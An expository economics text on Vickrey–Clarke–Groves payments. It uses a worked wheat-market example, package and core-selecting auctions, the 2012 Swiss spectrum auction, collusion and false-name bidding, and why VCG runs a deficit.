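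In a market with both buyers and sellers, the market-maker would still have to check identities. An outsider with no wheat and no use for any could register as both an eager buyer and a seller with no costs. The outsider would pay 11 for a unit under the first identity, deliver it under the second for 12, and keep 1.

### Is it unfair?

Ausubel and Milgrom report that people sometimes call Vickrey auctions unfair because two bidders can pay different prices for the same thing. In their example, both bidders made the same bid for the item they won, and one paid eight times as much as the other.

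Fairness could mean that the rule treats traders alike if they bid alike. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) calls a rule anonymous if traders who swap their costs also swap their profits. VCG is anonymous because a trader's profit equals its marginal contribution, which depends on the bids and not on who made them. If B and C swapped rows, C would pay 10 and B would pay 11. The two bidders who paid 8 and 1 had bid alike for one item but not for two. If both had bid 20 for the pair, both would have paid 8.

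Fairness could also mean one price for everyone. Hagen uses a condition called "no price envy", which holds if no trader would rather trade at someone else's price per unit. VCG fails it because C would rather buy at B's price and F would rather sell at E's. Hagen proves that any rule that meets this condition and pays nothing to people who sell nothing must pay everyone the same price per unit and let them sell as much as they want at that price. Citing Milgrom, he adds that companies like such rules because their bidders never have to explain to a boss or a shareholder why a rival got a better price.

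No truthful and efficient rule can satisfy both ideas in this market, because Holmström's theorem rules out a common price. The choice between them depends partly on what C has lost. C pays 11, the lowest price that clears the market, and Delacrétaz and colleagues show that whenever clearing prices exist, every trader does at least as well under VCG as at any of them. C would therefore gain nothing if the market-maker moved everyone to a single clearing price. A and B would lose their discounts, and the market-maker would save what those discounts cost. C has a stronger complaint if it helps pay for the discounts through taxes or fees, or if it competes with A in selling bread and A's cheaper wheat gives A an advantage.

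Hagen writes that people may see a rule as fair even if it doesn't set a uniform price, and instead charges different prices for different units, or even to different traders.

### Resale and side deals

If everyone has been honest, a buyer who pays less than another has no reason to resell to them after the market closes. Each unit that traded is worth at least 14 to the buyer who holds it, and nobody who wants another unit would pay more than 11. B paid 10 for its unit but would not resell it for 11, because the unit is worth 18 to B.

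B and C can lower their payments without merging if they make a deal beforehand. Suppose C stays out and B reports values of 18, 15, 11 and 9, as the merged buyer would. B gets two units for 18 and sells one to C for 9. B's own unit then costs it 9 instead of 10, and C pays 9 instead of 11. C has to trust B to hand over the unit, and both have to keep the deal secret.

In some deals, one trader only has to pay another to misreport. B's second bid gains B nothing but costs A 3, so both would gain if A paid B 1 to withdraw it. D could likewise pay E to overstate the cost of E's unsold unit, which would help D and cost E nothing. Under VCG, honesty is the best choice for a trader acting alone, but traders can still gain by lying together.

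In Hagen's model, a buyer wants identical units from several sellers with rising marginal costs and will take any quantity. A rule is "reallocation-proof" if no group of sellers can gain by misreporting their costs together, even if they pass money and units among themselves afterwards. Hagen proves that a rule is reallocation-proof only if it offers every seller the same price per unit, fixed before anyone reports, and lets each sell as much as it likes. The buyer may also pay or charge each seller a lump sum that doesn't depend on the reports.

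A fixed price works because sellers cannot gain by making deals with each other. At 11.50, D sells three units and E and F sell one each. These are all the units that cost less than 11.50, so moving production from one seller to another could only raise the group's costs. A false report would not change the price a seller receives for each unit.

To show that nothing else works, Hagen begins with bribes. If E's report could change D's profit, D could sometimes pay E to lie, as it could under VCG. So each seller must face prices that the others can't affect. The buyer must also pay everyone the same for each unit, or one seller could profit by supplying another's units. Suppose the buyer promises E 13 a unit and F only 7. E sells both its units, which cost 6 and 12, and F sells nothing, because its first unit costs 8. E could then claim it can supply a third unit, pay F 10 to make it, and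 collect 13. E would gain 3 and F would gain 2.

Hagen says that his results have natural counterparts for a seller facing several buyers. He doesn't model a market-maker who matches buyers with sellers. In that setting, a fixed price creates another difficulty because the quantity is limited. If the market-maker guesses a price of 9.50, buyers want six units but sellers offer only four. The gains are then at most 45, compared with 49 in the efficient allocation, and they are smaller if B's second unit, worth 11, displaces a more valuable one.

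The market-maker also has to decide who goes without. If it draws lots among the six requests, C gets a unit two times in three. C could ask a friend with no use for wheat to put in a request too. The chance that at least one of them gets a unit then rises to six in seven, but C might end up paying 9.50 for a second unit worth 9 to it. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows more generally that fixed prices resist collusion when the number of items is unlimited, but that when items are scarce, colluders can overbid to win more of them, and honest bidders may lose out.

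Traders may find it too risky to exchange units or money, because competition authorities can detect such deals more easily than a private agreement about what to bid. Hagen therefore also considers a weaker requirement, that no group can lie jointly, without any exchange, and make one of its members better off without making another worse off. No efficient rule meets this requirement. VCG fails it too, because E's overstatement helps D without making E worse off.

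Suppose a buyer needs exactly one unit, from either D or E, and traders can't gain by lying together. Then a joint lie that doesn't change the quantities can't change the payments either, so D must receive a fixed amount x whenever D supplies the unit and a fixed amount y whenever E does. Let D's cost be 7. When E's cost is 8, D should supply the unit, and D will be honest only if x − 7 is at least y. When E's cost is 6, E should supply it, and D will be honest only if y is at least x − 7. So x − y must be exactly 7. But if D's cost were 7.50, the same argument would make x − y exactly 7.50. Since x and y can't depend on a cost that only D knows, no choice of them keeps D honest at both costs.

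So a buyer or market-maker who insists on the efficient allocation has to accept some risk of collusion. Kudva and colleagues study how large this risk is in VCG sales of identical items where each bidder wants one. Colluders do best when some of them bid their true values and the rest bid zero. They win no more items than they would by bidding honestly, and the other bidders are no worse off. The losses are in the seller's revenue and the total value of the allocation. If bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders restores the expected total value to at least its level without collusion. Kudva and colleagues conclude that only large groups of colluders do VCG much harm.

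If B's two bids belonged to separate people, they could get the same discount by colluding to withdraw the bid of 11, so that the winner would pay 10. Because B owns both bids, VCG charges it 10 without B having to hide the second one.

### What the differences are for

We can also describe VCG as giving each trader a list of prices for a first unit, a second unit and so on, and letting the trader take as many units as it wants.

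| Trader | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A can buy at | 9 | 10 | 11 | 3 units |
| B can buy at | 10 | 12 | – | 1 unit |
| C can buy at | 11 | 12 | – | 1 unit |
| D can sell at | 15 | 14 | 12 | 3 units |
| E can sell at | 14 | 11 | – | 1 unit |
| F can sell at | 12 | 11 | – | 1 unit |

Together, the traders choose to buy five units and sell five. Every price on a trader's list is a bid or a cost that someone else reported, and the lists differ because each one leaves out a different trader's numbers. The main reply to the charge of discrimination is that B and C pay different prices because neither can be allowed to set its own.

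When each trader trades only one unit, a single price for each side can also make honest bidding best. Vickrey showed this for a seller offering a fixed number of units to bidders who each want one, with every winner paying the highest rejected bid. A winner's only bid has been accepted, so it can't set the price, as it could if winners paid the lowest accepted bid. He added that the method fails once someone wants two units, because the bid for the second unit can affect the price of the first. A buyer of two is not the same as two buyers of one, he wrote, because combining them creates "a built-in collusion and community of interest".

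Kudva and colleagues also note that a single price computed from everyone's bids can't ensure truthful bidding, because a winner could change its bid to lower the price. For bidders who want one item each, they avoid this problem by working up from the lowest bid and never setting the price below a bid they have already used. Anyone whose bid helps to set the price therefore can't profit from it, but some items may go unsold or to the wrong bidders.

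The small market shows the problem with charging all buyers the same price. If all three pay 11, B's own second bid sets the price, and B can lower it to 10 by reporting 9 instead. If all three pay 10 whatever B reports, B wants a second unit, which is worth 11 to it, and buyers ask for six units when sellers offer only five at that price. For both B and C to report honestly and the units to go where they are worth most, B must pay 10 and C must pay 11.

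## Payments for packages of different goods

The market-maker could rank bids for wheat one unit at a time because the units were identical and each trader's marginal value fell with each additional unit. In many markets, the goods differ and some buyers want them only in combination. A mobile operator may have little use for radio frequencies in the north of a country unless it also gets them in the south. In a combinatorial auction, bidders name prices for packages of goods, and in a combinatorial exchange, sellers compete as well.

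The VCG formula stays the same, and Ausubel and Milgrom point out that it does not require falling marginal values. But the payments are no longer sums of other people's bids for single units, and VCG can perform much worse than it does in the wheat market.

### Two sellers and a buyer who needs both

Seller X owns item a and seller Y owns item b. X's cost of giving up a is 2, and Y's cost of giving up b is 3. Buyer P would pay 12 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, so the items are complements for P, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Buyer Q would pay 5 for a and has no use for b. The efficient allocation gives P both items, for gains of 12 − 2 − 3 = 7. Selling a to Q would gain only 5 − 2 = 3.

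| Trader | Trade | Others' best total without the trader | Others' total in the chosen allocation | VCG transfer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | buys a and b | 3 | −5 | pays 8 | 4 |
| Q | none | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| X | sells a | 0 | 9 | receives 9 | 7 |
| Y | sells b | 3 | 10 | receives 7 | 4 |

P needs both sellers, but X receives 2 more than Y despite having a lower cost. Without X, there is no trade, because P and Q both need a. Without Y, P cannot trade, but X can still sell to Q for a gain of 3. The total gain from trade therefore falls by 7 if X leaves and by only 4 if Y leaves.

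Q buys nothing and pays nothing, but its bid changes what P pays and what Y receives. If Q were absent, P would pay 5 instead of 8, Y would receive 10 instead of 7, and X would still receive 9.

This market has a clearing price for each item. P buys both items and Q buys neither when the price of a is between 5 and 9, the price of b is between 3 and 7, and the two prices total at most 12. Under VCG, P pays the lowest total in this range, 5 + 3 = 8. X receives the highest price for a, 9, and Y receives the highest price for b, 7. These payments total 16, which is more than the pair is worth to P, so the market-maker must cover the shortfall of 8 or use one of the balanced payment rules designed for exchanges.

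Finding the best set of trades is also harder with packages. Ten different items form 1,023 packages, and a bidder may have a separate value for each one. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, note that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Modern software can usually solve it, though it has to do so once with all participants and again without each winner in turn.

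### Two licences that sell for nothing

Ausubel and Milgrom give an example in which VCG raises no money. A government offers two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 would pay up to $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay up to $2 billion for a single licence. The efficient allocation gives bidders 2 and 3 one licence each.

Without bidder 2, the highest total value the other bidders could get is $2 billion, either from bidder 1 winning the pair or from bidder 3 winning a licence. In the chosen allocation they also get $2 billion, all of it going to bidder 3. Bidder 2 pays the difference, which is zero. By the same calculation, bidder 3 also pays zero.

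If the government had sold the two licences as a single lot, three bidders would have been willing to pay $2 billion for it, and a rising-price auction should have fetched about that much. VCG payments don't reflect this competition because they are calculated by removing one winner at a time. Neither bidder 2 nor bidder 3 alone deprives anyone of anything, but together they deprive bidder 1 of a package worth $2 billion to it.

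Adding a bidder can reduce the seller's revenue. With only bidders 1 and 2, the winner would pay $2 billion. If bidder 3 joins with a value of v billion dollars for one licence, where v is between 0 and 2, bidders 2 and 3 win. Bidder 3 pays nothing and bidder 2 pays 2 − v billion dollars, so the government's revenue falls by a dollar for each extra dollar that bidder 3 bids.

### Colluding losers and false names

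Traders in the wheat market could collude to reduce their payments, but when goods are complements, bidders who ought to lose can collude to win. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each. Bidder 1 should then get both licences, and would if everyone bid honestly. But if bidders 2 and 3 both claim a value of $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing. Each gains $0.5 billion, the government gets no money, and the licences are worth $1 billion to their holders instead of $2 billion.

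Neither bidder could do this alone. If bidder 2 claimed $2 billion and bidder 3 bid honestly, both would win, but bidder 2 would pay $1.5 billion for something worth $0.5 billion to it, while bidder 3 would still pay nothing. Each bidder's exaggeration lowers the other's price, so bidder 2 has to trust bidder 3 to exaggerate as well.

A single bidder can avoid having to trust a partner by entering under two names. Suppose one company values a licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion. It registers as two bidders, each offering $2 billion for one licence, and wins both for nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom credit the first studies of such "false-name bidding" to Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara. A buyer in the wheat market never gains by splitting up, but here each name's bid lowers the other's payment.

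Sellers can use the same trick. If one person owned both a and b, VCG would pay that person 12, because P would get nothing without a and b. By registering as X and Y, the owner would receive 9 + 7 = 16.

Some genuine mergers become unprofitable for the same reason. With the original values, bidders 2 and 3 each win a $2 billion licence for nothing, so their combined profit is $4 billion. If they merged before the auction, the merged company would pay $2 billion, the value of the pair to bidder 1. They would therefore merge only if combining their operations added more than $2 billion to the value of the licences. They would reject a merger that added $1 billion, even though it would benefit the economy.

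Limited budgets can also remove the incentive to bid truthfully. In another example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a bidder with $1.2 billion to spend values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion. One rival offers $800 million for a single licence. A second will offer either $1.1 billion or nothing, depending on what it can buy elsewhere. The bidder's VCG payment would be $800 million in both cases, which it can afford, but it cannot bid more than $1.2 billion for any package. If the second rival offers nothing, the bidder should win both licences, which requires bidding less than $400 million for a single licence. If the second rival offers $1.1 billion, the bidder should win one licence, which requires bidding more than $800 million for it, so no bid is right in both cases.

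The complexity of package auctions doesn't explain why sellers so rarely use VCG, since Chile has bought school milk and London has bought bus services through package auctions with other payment rules. Ausubel and Milgrom think the risk of very low revenue is decisive against VCG for most practical purposes.

### Why substitutes prevent these problems

Suppose that bidder 1 in the licence example instead values each licence at $1 billion on its own, so that the pair is still worth $2 billion to it. Bidders 2 and 3 then pay $1 billion each, because each keeps a licence from bidder 1. Adding bidder 3 raises the government's revenue from $1 billion to $2 billion. Losing bidders who value a licence at $0.5 billion would have to pay $1 billion for it if they colluded to win, and so would a company bidding under two names.

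Goods are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price on one never lowers that bidder's demand for another. Bidder 1 originally violated this condition, since a high price for one licence would have made it give up on both. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if all bidders see the goods as substitutes, VCG has four properties in an auction with one seller:

- The seller and any group of bidders get at least as much as they could by trading among themselves.
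- An extra bidder never reduces the seller's revenue or raises another bidder's profit.
- Bidding under several names never pays.
- Losing bidders cannot gain by colluding.

This is because, when goods are substitutes, a bidder adds less value to a large group than to a small one. The table gives the largest total value, in billions of dollars, that the seller can create with each group of bidders.

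| Bidders present | Bidder 1 wants only the pair | Bidder 1 values each licence at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |

When bidder 1 wants only the pair, bidder 2 adds no value to a market with only the seller and bidder 1, but adds 2 once bidder 3 is there. Bidder 3 also adds 2 when bidder 2 is there. VCG lets each bidder keep the value it adds, so bidders 2 and 3 keep the whole 4. The seller and bidder 1 get nothing, although they could have made 2 by trading with each other. When bidder 1 values the licences separately, bidders 2 and 3 add 1 each, so they keep 2 in total and the seller gets the other 2.

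The general argument starts with a group of bidders who have divided the goods among themselves. When a newcomer takes some of the goods, the others are affected as if the prices of those goods had risen. Since the goods are substitutes, the others now value the remaining ones at least as much as before. The larger the group, the more value the others lose by giving up a given package, and the less a further bidder adds to the total value by taking it.

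If several winners leave one after another, each departure reduces the total gains from trade by at least as much as it would if only that winner left. The group's contribution is therefore at least the sum of its members' separate contributions, which are their VCG profits. This leaves the seller and the remaining bidders with at least what they could make by trading among themselves. Because the losses rise in this way, bidders also can't profit from using false names, as with buyers in the wheat market.

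The substitutes condition is close to necessary for avoiding these problems. Suppose the bidders' possible values include every additive function, in which a package is worth the sum of its parts, and at least one function that violates the substitutes condition. Then, with at least four potential bidders, each problem arises for some values, even if only one bidder has complements. A seller therefore cannot rule out these problems without ruling out complements, which are the main reason for allowing package bids.

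For identical goods, the condition is that marginal values never rise, which holds for every trader in the wheat market. But the first of the four properties can still fail when there are several sellers. *Core selection*, a paper on markets in which participants can both buy and sell, gives examples where it fails even though all the goods are substitutes for everyone. In the wheat market, the dissatisfied party is the market-maker, who loses 16 by running the market. *Core selection* also shows that no group of traders can gain by leaving to trade without the auctioneer. For example, X, Y and P make 15 between them under VCG and could make only 7 on their own.

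Complements can also leave a market without clearing prices. Suppose bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for a pair of licences and a single rival will pay $1.5 billion for either one. Bidder 1 should win, but the rival will stop asking for a licence only if each costs at least $1.5 billion. The pair would then cost $3 billion, which is more than bidder 1 will pay, so no clearing prices exist. VCG still works here, giving bidder 1 the pair for $1.5 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom cite a result of Milgrom's that clearing prices are certain to exist if every bidder sees the goods as substitutes, the same condition that prevents the problems with VCG.

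### Payments that no group would reject

The core is the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by trading among themselves. The zero-revenue outcome lies outside it, because the government and bidder 1 could both gain from a deal worth $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom justify the core as a standard by imagining brokers who compete to hire the participants. A broker earns the value its hires can create together, minus their wages. If brokers compete until none can make a profit, the wages are exactly the payoffs in the core. In the zero-revenue outcome, a broker could hire the government and bidder 1 for almost nothing and keep nearly $2 billion.

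A core-selecting auction chooses the efficient allocation and then raises the VCG payments until no group has such an objection. Prasad and colleagues describe the requirement as a VCG price for groups. For every group of winners,

the group's total payment ≥ (others' best total without the group) − (others' total in the chosen allocation)

and no winner pays more than its bid. For a group of one, this says that the winner must pay at least its VCG payment. For bidders 2 and 3 together, the right-hand side is $2 billion, so they have to pay at least that much between them.

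Many payments may satisfy these conditions. Most designs choose the lowest total, and a rule by Robert Day and Peter Cramton then picks the payments closest to the VCG payments. Here that means $1 billion from each winner. Prasad and colleagues adapt a larger example from Day and Cramton, with three items we can treat as licences for the north, the centre and the south. Three bidders each offer 20 for a different region. Their rivals offer 10 for any single region, 28 for the north and centre, 26 for the north and south, 23 for the centre and south, and 41 for all three.

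The three regional bidders win, and VCG charges each of them 10. The total of 30 is less than the 41 that a rival offered for everything, so together they must pay 11 more. Splitting the increase equally would make each payment 13.67, but the north and centre would then pay 27.33 between them, less than the 28 that a rival offered for those two regions. The payments closest to the VCG payments that match both rival offers are 14 for the north, 14 for the centre and 13 for the south.

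### What the core costs in truthfulness

These payments give the winners a reason to understate their values. If the north bidder reports 12 instead of 20, it still wins, and the auctioneer cannot charge it more than 12. The payments must still cover the offers of 28 and 26, so the centre pays 16 and the south 14. The north bidder saves 2 at the others' expense. It could save almost 4 by reporting just over 10, its VCG payment, but no more than that, because below 10 it would lose the licence.

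In general, a winner's largest possible gain from lying is its payment minus its VCG payment. In this example those gains are 4, 4 and 3, which add up to 11, the difference between the core total and the VCG total. Among core payments, those with the lowest total therefore also minimize the sum of these gains. Prasad and colleagues credit this result to Day and Milgrom and to Day and Raghavan.

Milgrom and Day (2006), in *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions*, also state that choosing the lowest total means the seller's revenue never falls when a bid rises. This is true of the two licences, where the government gets $2 billion whatever bidder 3 offers, but not of the three regions, where the total falls from 42 to 41 when the north bidder raises its report from 12 to 20.

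The more serious danger is that several winners understate their values at once. In the two-licence example, bidders 2 and 3 would each like the other to pay most of the $2 billion. If both report $0.9 billion, bidder 1 wins both licences, and the value created falls from $4 billion to $2 billion.

By Holmström's theorem, if bidders could have any values at all, VCG is the only truthful and efficient rule under which losers pay nothing. So if the VCG payments are outside the core, no truthful rule selects the core. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, extend the result to rules under which honest bidding only has to be best on average.

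When bidders respond to the incentive to lie, the core-selecting rule gives lower expected efficiency and revenue than VCG in the simple setting that Goeree and Lien study, and its outcomes are on average further from the core defined by bidders' true values. According to Prasad and colleagues, however, Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov found cases where the core-selecting rule comes closer to the true core than VCG does. The evidence on both sides comes from auctions with fewer than ten items and fewer than ten bidders, because bidders' best strategies are so hard to calculate.

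The auctioneer can guarantee a core outcome only for the reported bids. Prasad and colleagues argue that this is still useful to a regulator, since no loser can show from its own bid that it offered more than the winners paid. But the guarantee doesn't show that the right bidders won.

### The Swiss auction of 2012

In February 2012, Switzerland held a single auction for the rights to use its mobile frequencies until the end of 2028. The three existing operators, Orange, Sunrise and Swisscom, were the only winners. *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012), published by the communications regulator ComCom, lists what each operator won and paid.

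| | Orange | Sunrise | Swisscom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 900 MHz bands | 30 MHz | 50 MHz | 50 MHz |
| 1800 MHz band | 50 MHz | 40 MHz | 60 MHz |
| 2.1 GHz band | 40 MHz | 20 MHz | 60 MHz |
| 2.6 GHz band, paired | 40 MHz | 50 MHz | 40 MHz |
| 2.6 GHz band, unpaired | – | – | 45 MHz |
| Total | 160 MHz | 160 MHz | 255 MHz |
| Price (million francs) | 154.7 | 481.7 | 359.8 |

Sunrise paid 122 million francs more than Swisscom for 95 MHz less. It paid three times as much as Orange for the same total amount of spectrum. Sunrise (2012) correctly told the press that it had secured almost 40% of the valuable low frequencies, which travel further and reach better into buildings, but Swisscom got the same amount of them. Sunrise won more than Swisscom only in the paired part of 2.6 GHz, where it got one extra block with a minimum price of 8.3 million francs.

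In the auction, the regulator first raised prices for ten categories of frequency blocks, and bidders said how many blocks they wanted at each price. They could then submit sealed bids for other packages. A computer chose the combination of bids with the highest total value, accepting at most one from each bidder. A further round of bidding determined which frequencies each winner received.

ComCom's *Auktionsregeln für die kombinierte Vergabe von Frequenzspektrum* (2011), the official rules, required each winner's main price to be at least the minimum price of its blocks and no more than its bid. The prices also had to be high enough that no other bidder or group was willing to pay more than the winners did. Among such prices, ComCom chose those with the lowest total and, if several sets tied, the set with the smallest sum of squared distances from the winners' VCG payments (or from the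 minimum prices, where these were higher). This is the Day–Cramton rule with minimum prices added. The main tender document, ComCom's *Invitation to tender for frequency blocks* (2010), gives only an overview of the auction and describes the main prices as the lowest that the winners "(together)" would have had to bid. It also barred companies under common management from entering separately, which limits false-name bidding.

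These conditions protect bidders who offered more than the winners paid, but they don't require winners to pay similar prices for similar blocks. Each winner's price still depends mainly on the other two bidders' offers.

Orange's price shows this most clearly. The minimum prices of its blocks add up to at least 154.2 million francs, so it paid at most half a million more than the minimum. This is partly because the rules limited each bidder to 50 MHz in the two low bands. Sunrise and Swisscom had both reached the limit, so without Orange, neither could have added Orange's low frequencies to its own. Sunrise paid about 2.5 times its minimum and Swisscom about 1.4 times.

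Unless the core conditions shifted the prices a great deal, Orange and Swisscom must have offered much more for what Sunrise won than Orange and Sunrise offered for what Swisscom won. Swisscom's offers for larger packages could raise Sunrise's price but not Swisscom's, just as B's losing bid in the wheat market raises C's payment but not B's. The rules provided for telling bidders the winners, their blocks and their payments, but not the losing bids, so the fees alone are not enough to tell whether Swisscom wanted the larger packages or bid on them to make Sunrise pay more.

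ComCom said that its rule encouraged bidders to reveal what they were willing to pay rather than bid strategically. This holds for pure VCG payments when a bidder cares only about its own profit. The claim is less convincing here because the rule was core-selecting and the three bidders would compete with each other for the next sixteen years. A bidder may gain from weakening a rival even if its own price stays the same.

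### Later auctions and new designs

Other governments adopted similar rules. In Britain, *The Wireless Telegraphy (Licence Award) Regulations 2012* chose among the permitted prices for specific frequencies by minimising the "opportunity cost variance". In 2013 Austria's regulator, RTR, charged what its auction rules call "minimum core prices". RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013) says that less aggressive bidding by the three contenders would have raised far less money, and that revenues from earlier auctions of this type had varied widely with the amount of competition. Prasad and colleagues also list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands and Portugal among the countries that have used core-selecting auctions, and mention proposals to use them for advertising, wind farm sites and electricity.

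The United States used VCG payments in one part of its "incentive auction", which ended in 2017 and moved frequencies from television stations to mobile operators. Some winners paid nothing for certain packages even though losers had bid competitively for them. According to Prasad and colleagues, Ausubel and others suggested that a core-selecting rule could have prevented some of these cases, though it would have caused practical difficulties in other stages.

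Switzerland has since moved away from its 2012 design. ComCom's *Verfahren für die Vergabe der neu verfügbaren Mobilfunkfrequenzen* (2018) set out a clock auction, in which the auctioneer raises the price of each type of block until demand no longer exceeds supply. For the next award, ComCom's draft *Invitation to tender for mobile radio frequencies* lets operators apply for one of three identical portfolios at a fixed price before a rising-price auction for the rest. The draft tender documents, including ComCom's *Auction rules* (2025), date from October 2025.

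Marsden, of the consultancy NERA, blames the formats of both earlier auctions for leaving Swisscom with much more spectrum than its competitors, and doubts that either outcome was fully efficient. He says that when operators are unequal, the larger one is likely to end up with more. Because the two auctions used different formats, the 2012 payment rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An unequal result could be efficient if the largest operator has the most customers to serve.

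Newer research tries to recover some truthfulness by using what the seller already knows. VCG sets prices as if each bidder's values could have been zero. Prasad and colleagues replace the zero with the weakest values consistent with the seller's knowledge. If the seller in the three-region example knows that the centre is worth at least 17 to its bidder and the south at least 15 to its bidder, the prices become 10 for the north, 17 for the centre and 15 for the south. Bidding honestly is still best, because a bidder's own report doesn't affect its price as long as it wins.

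These prices are not yet in the core, since the north and centre together pay 27 and a rival offered 28. The new rule therefore raises the north's price to 11, for a total of 43. Only the north bidder can now gain from lying, and by at most 1. Under the Day–Cramton rule, the three bidders could gain up to 11 in total.

If the seller also knew that the north was worth at least 11 to its bidder, the truthful prices would be 11, 17 and 15, which are in the core. Prasad and colleagues prove that a truthful core-selecting auction is possible in such cases if the set of possible values is convex and includes its boundary. Their method is practical for fairly large auctions, typically taking 47 seconds to compute the new truthful prices with 128 items and 500 bids.

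The method depends on the seller having correct information. If the centre were worth only 16 to its bidder, that bidder would face a price of 17 and choose not to buy it, even though no rival had offered more than 10 for the centre alone.

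## Why VCG runs a deficit when both sides are paid truthfully

In the wheat market, the three buyers pay 51 and the three sellers receive 67, so the market-maker has a deficit of 16. The deficit arises because both sides have private information. If the market-maker already knew the sellers' costs, it could pay them 35, collect 51 from the buyers and keep 16. If it knew the buyers' values, it could charge them the full 84, pay the sellers 67 and keep 17.

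### Gains that count twice

Add up the profits of all six traders. The total is the value of the units bought, minus the cost of the units sold, plus whatever money the market-maker puts in. Under VCG each trader's profit is that trader's marginal contribution, so

budget deficit = (sum of marginal contributions) − (gains from trade)

The buyers contribute 21, 8 and 4, and the sellers contribute 20, 8 and 4, for a total of 65. Subtracting the gains of 49 leaves a deficit of 16.

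The contributions add up to more than the gains because every trade needs a buyer and a seller, and each gets credit for it. If only B and F were in the market, they would trade one unit and gain 18 − 8 = 10. If either were absent, there would be no trade, so each contributes 10. VCG therefore gives them a total profit of 20, and the market-maker pays the 10 that the trade doesn't cover.

Competition reduces this double counting, since a trader who is easy to replace contributes little. With the same fourteen values and costs, the deficit depends on who owns them. If each belonged to a separate person, the deficit would be 5. With the actual six traders, it is 16. If the buyers merged into one company and the sellers into another, it would be 49, the whole gain from trade.

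A different truthful payment rule would not help, because VCG already leaves the market-maker with the most money of any truthful and efficient mechanism in which nobody can lose. (The exception, again, is when the possible values have gaps. Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024), in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, compute cheaper payments for traders who have a known, finite list of possible values.)

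### The best clearing price for each trader

Any single price from 11 to 12 would balance the wheat market's budget, but buyers do best at 11 and sellers at 12. If the market-maker let everyone trade at their favourite clearing price, it would collect 55 for the five units and pay out 60. The shortfall of 5 is the width of the price range times the number of units traded.

Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that the VCG deficit is never smaller than this when identical units have a range of clearing prices, apart from an odd case in which one trader ends up with every unit. The reason is that all traders do at least as well under VCG as at the clearing price best for them. In the wheat market, A, B, D and E get 11 more in total because they own several bids, and adding this to the 5 gives a deficit of 16.

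D's payment shows why the result holds. Without D, C would lose its only unit, A would lose its third, and E would sell a second. At a price of 12, these changes would reduce C's profit by 3 and A's by 2, and leave E's unchanged. So the others gain 5 from D's presence even after paying D 36 for its three units, and VCG pays D 41. The same comparison works for any trader at any clearing price. The others already have the trades they like best at that price, so they can't gain by switching to the trades they would make without the trader.

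If each trader owns at most one object and wants at most one, the two amounts are equal. Delacrétaz and colleagues illustrate this with two people who should swap. Leon owns a rare book and William owns a stamp collection.

| | Value of the book | Value of the stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Leon (owns the book) | 5 | 7 |
| William (owns the stamps) | 3 | 2 |

Neither William nor Leon has any use for a second object. Swapping their objects raises the total value from 7 to 10. William gets an object worth 3 to him instead of 2, so VCG pays Leon 1. Leon gets an object worth 7 to him instead of 5, so VCG pays William 2. The market-maker therefore loses 3, which is the whole gain from the swap.

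Clearing prices lead to the same payments. Leon will swap if the stamps cost at most 2 more than the book, and William will swap if the book costs at most 1 more than the stamps. Leon sells the book and buys the stamps, so the most he can receive at any clearing prices is a net 1. The most William can receive is a net 2.

With one-object traders, the market-maker could therefore run VCG by publishing every set of clearing prices and letting each trader choose one. Leon might choose 1 for the book and 0 for the stamps, while William might choose 0 for the book and 2 for the stamps. A deficit arises because they choose different prices for the same objects. The deficit can never be negative, because payments cancel out at any single set of clearing prices and letting traders choose can only move money towards them. In the wheat market this method would not be truthful, because B's own second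 bid sets the lowest clearing price.

The deficit can disappear when nobody knows in advance who will buy and who will sell. Suppose three people each own one unit and could use two, and each unit is worth 10 to the first person, 6 to the second and 3 to the third. The efficient trade is for the third to sell to the first. The only clearing price is 6, at which the second is willing not to trade. Under VCG the first pays 6 and the third receives 6, so the budget balances.

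VCG can even make money if no clearing price exists. Suppose three people each own one glove, and a pair is worth 9, 7 and 5 to them, while a single glove is worth nothing. The efficient trade gives the first person a second glove. Without that person, the other two could have made a pair worth 7, so the first pays 7. Whoever gives up a glove receives nothing, because the first person could have bought the other person's glove instead. The market-maker keeps the 7. No clearing price exists because the leftover glove would have to be free, and everybody would want a second glove at that price.

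### When only the buyers need a reason to be honest

Clearing prices also limit VCG payments in ordinary auctions. Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, study a seller who owns all the objects and has no use for them. They prove that no buyer pays more under VCG than the same objects would cost at the lowest clearing prices, so a VCG auction never raises more than a sale at those prices.

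VCG may raise much less than a uniform clearing price. In one example, two buyers compete for three identical objects. Each values one object at 10, two at 18 and three at 20. One buyer gets two objects and the other gets one, and the only clearing price is 8, which would raise 24. Under VCG, the buyer with one object pays 2, because the other buyer would have gained 2 from a third object. The buyer with two objects pays 10, because the other would have gained 8 from a second object and 2 from a third. The seller gets 12 in total.

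The difference disappears if there are enough copies of the market. Gul and Stacchetti prove that when the objects are substitutes and the original market has m of them, m + 1 copies are enough for every buyer to pay the lowest clearing prices. If one buyer leaves, the other copies can absorb the buyer's objects, one per copy. One extra object adds its lowest clearing price to the total value in a copy, so the buyer's payment is the sum of those prices. In the example, two copies are enough.

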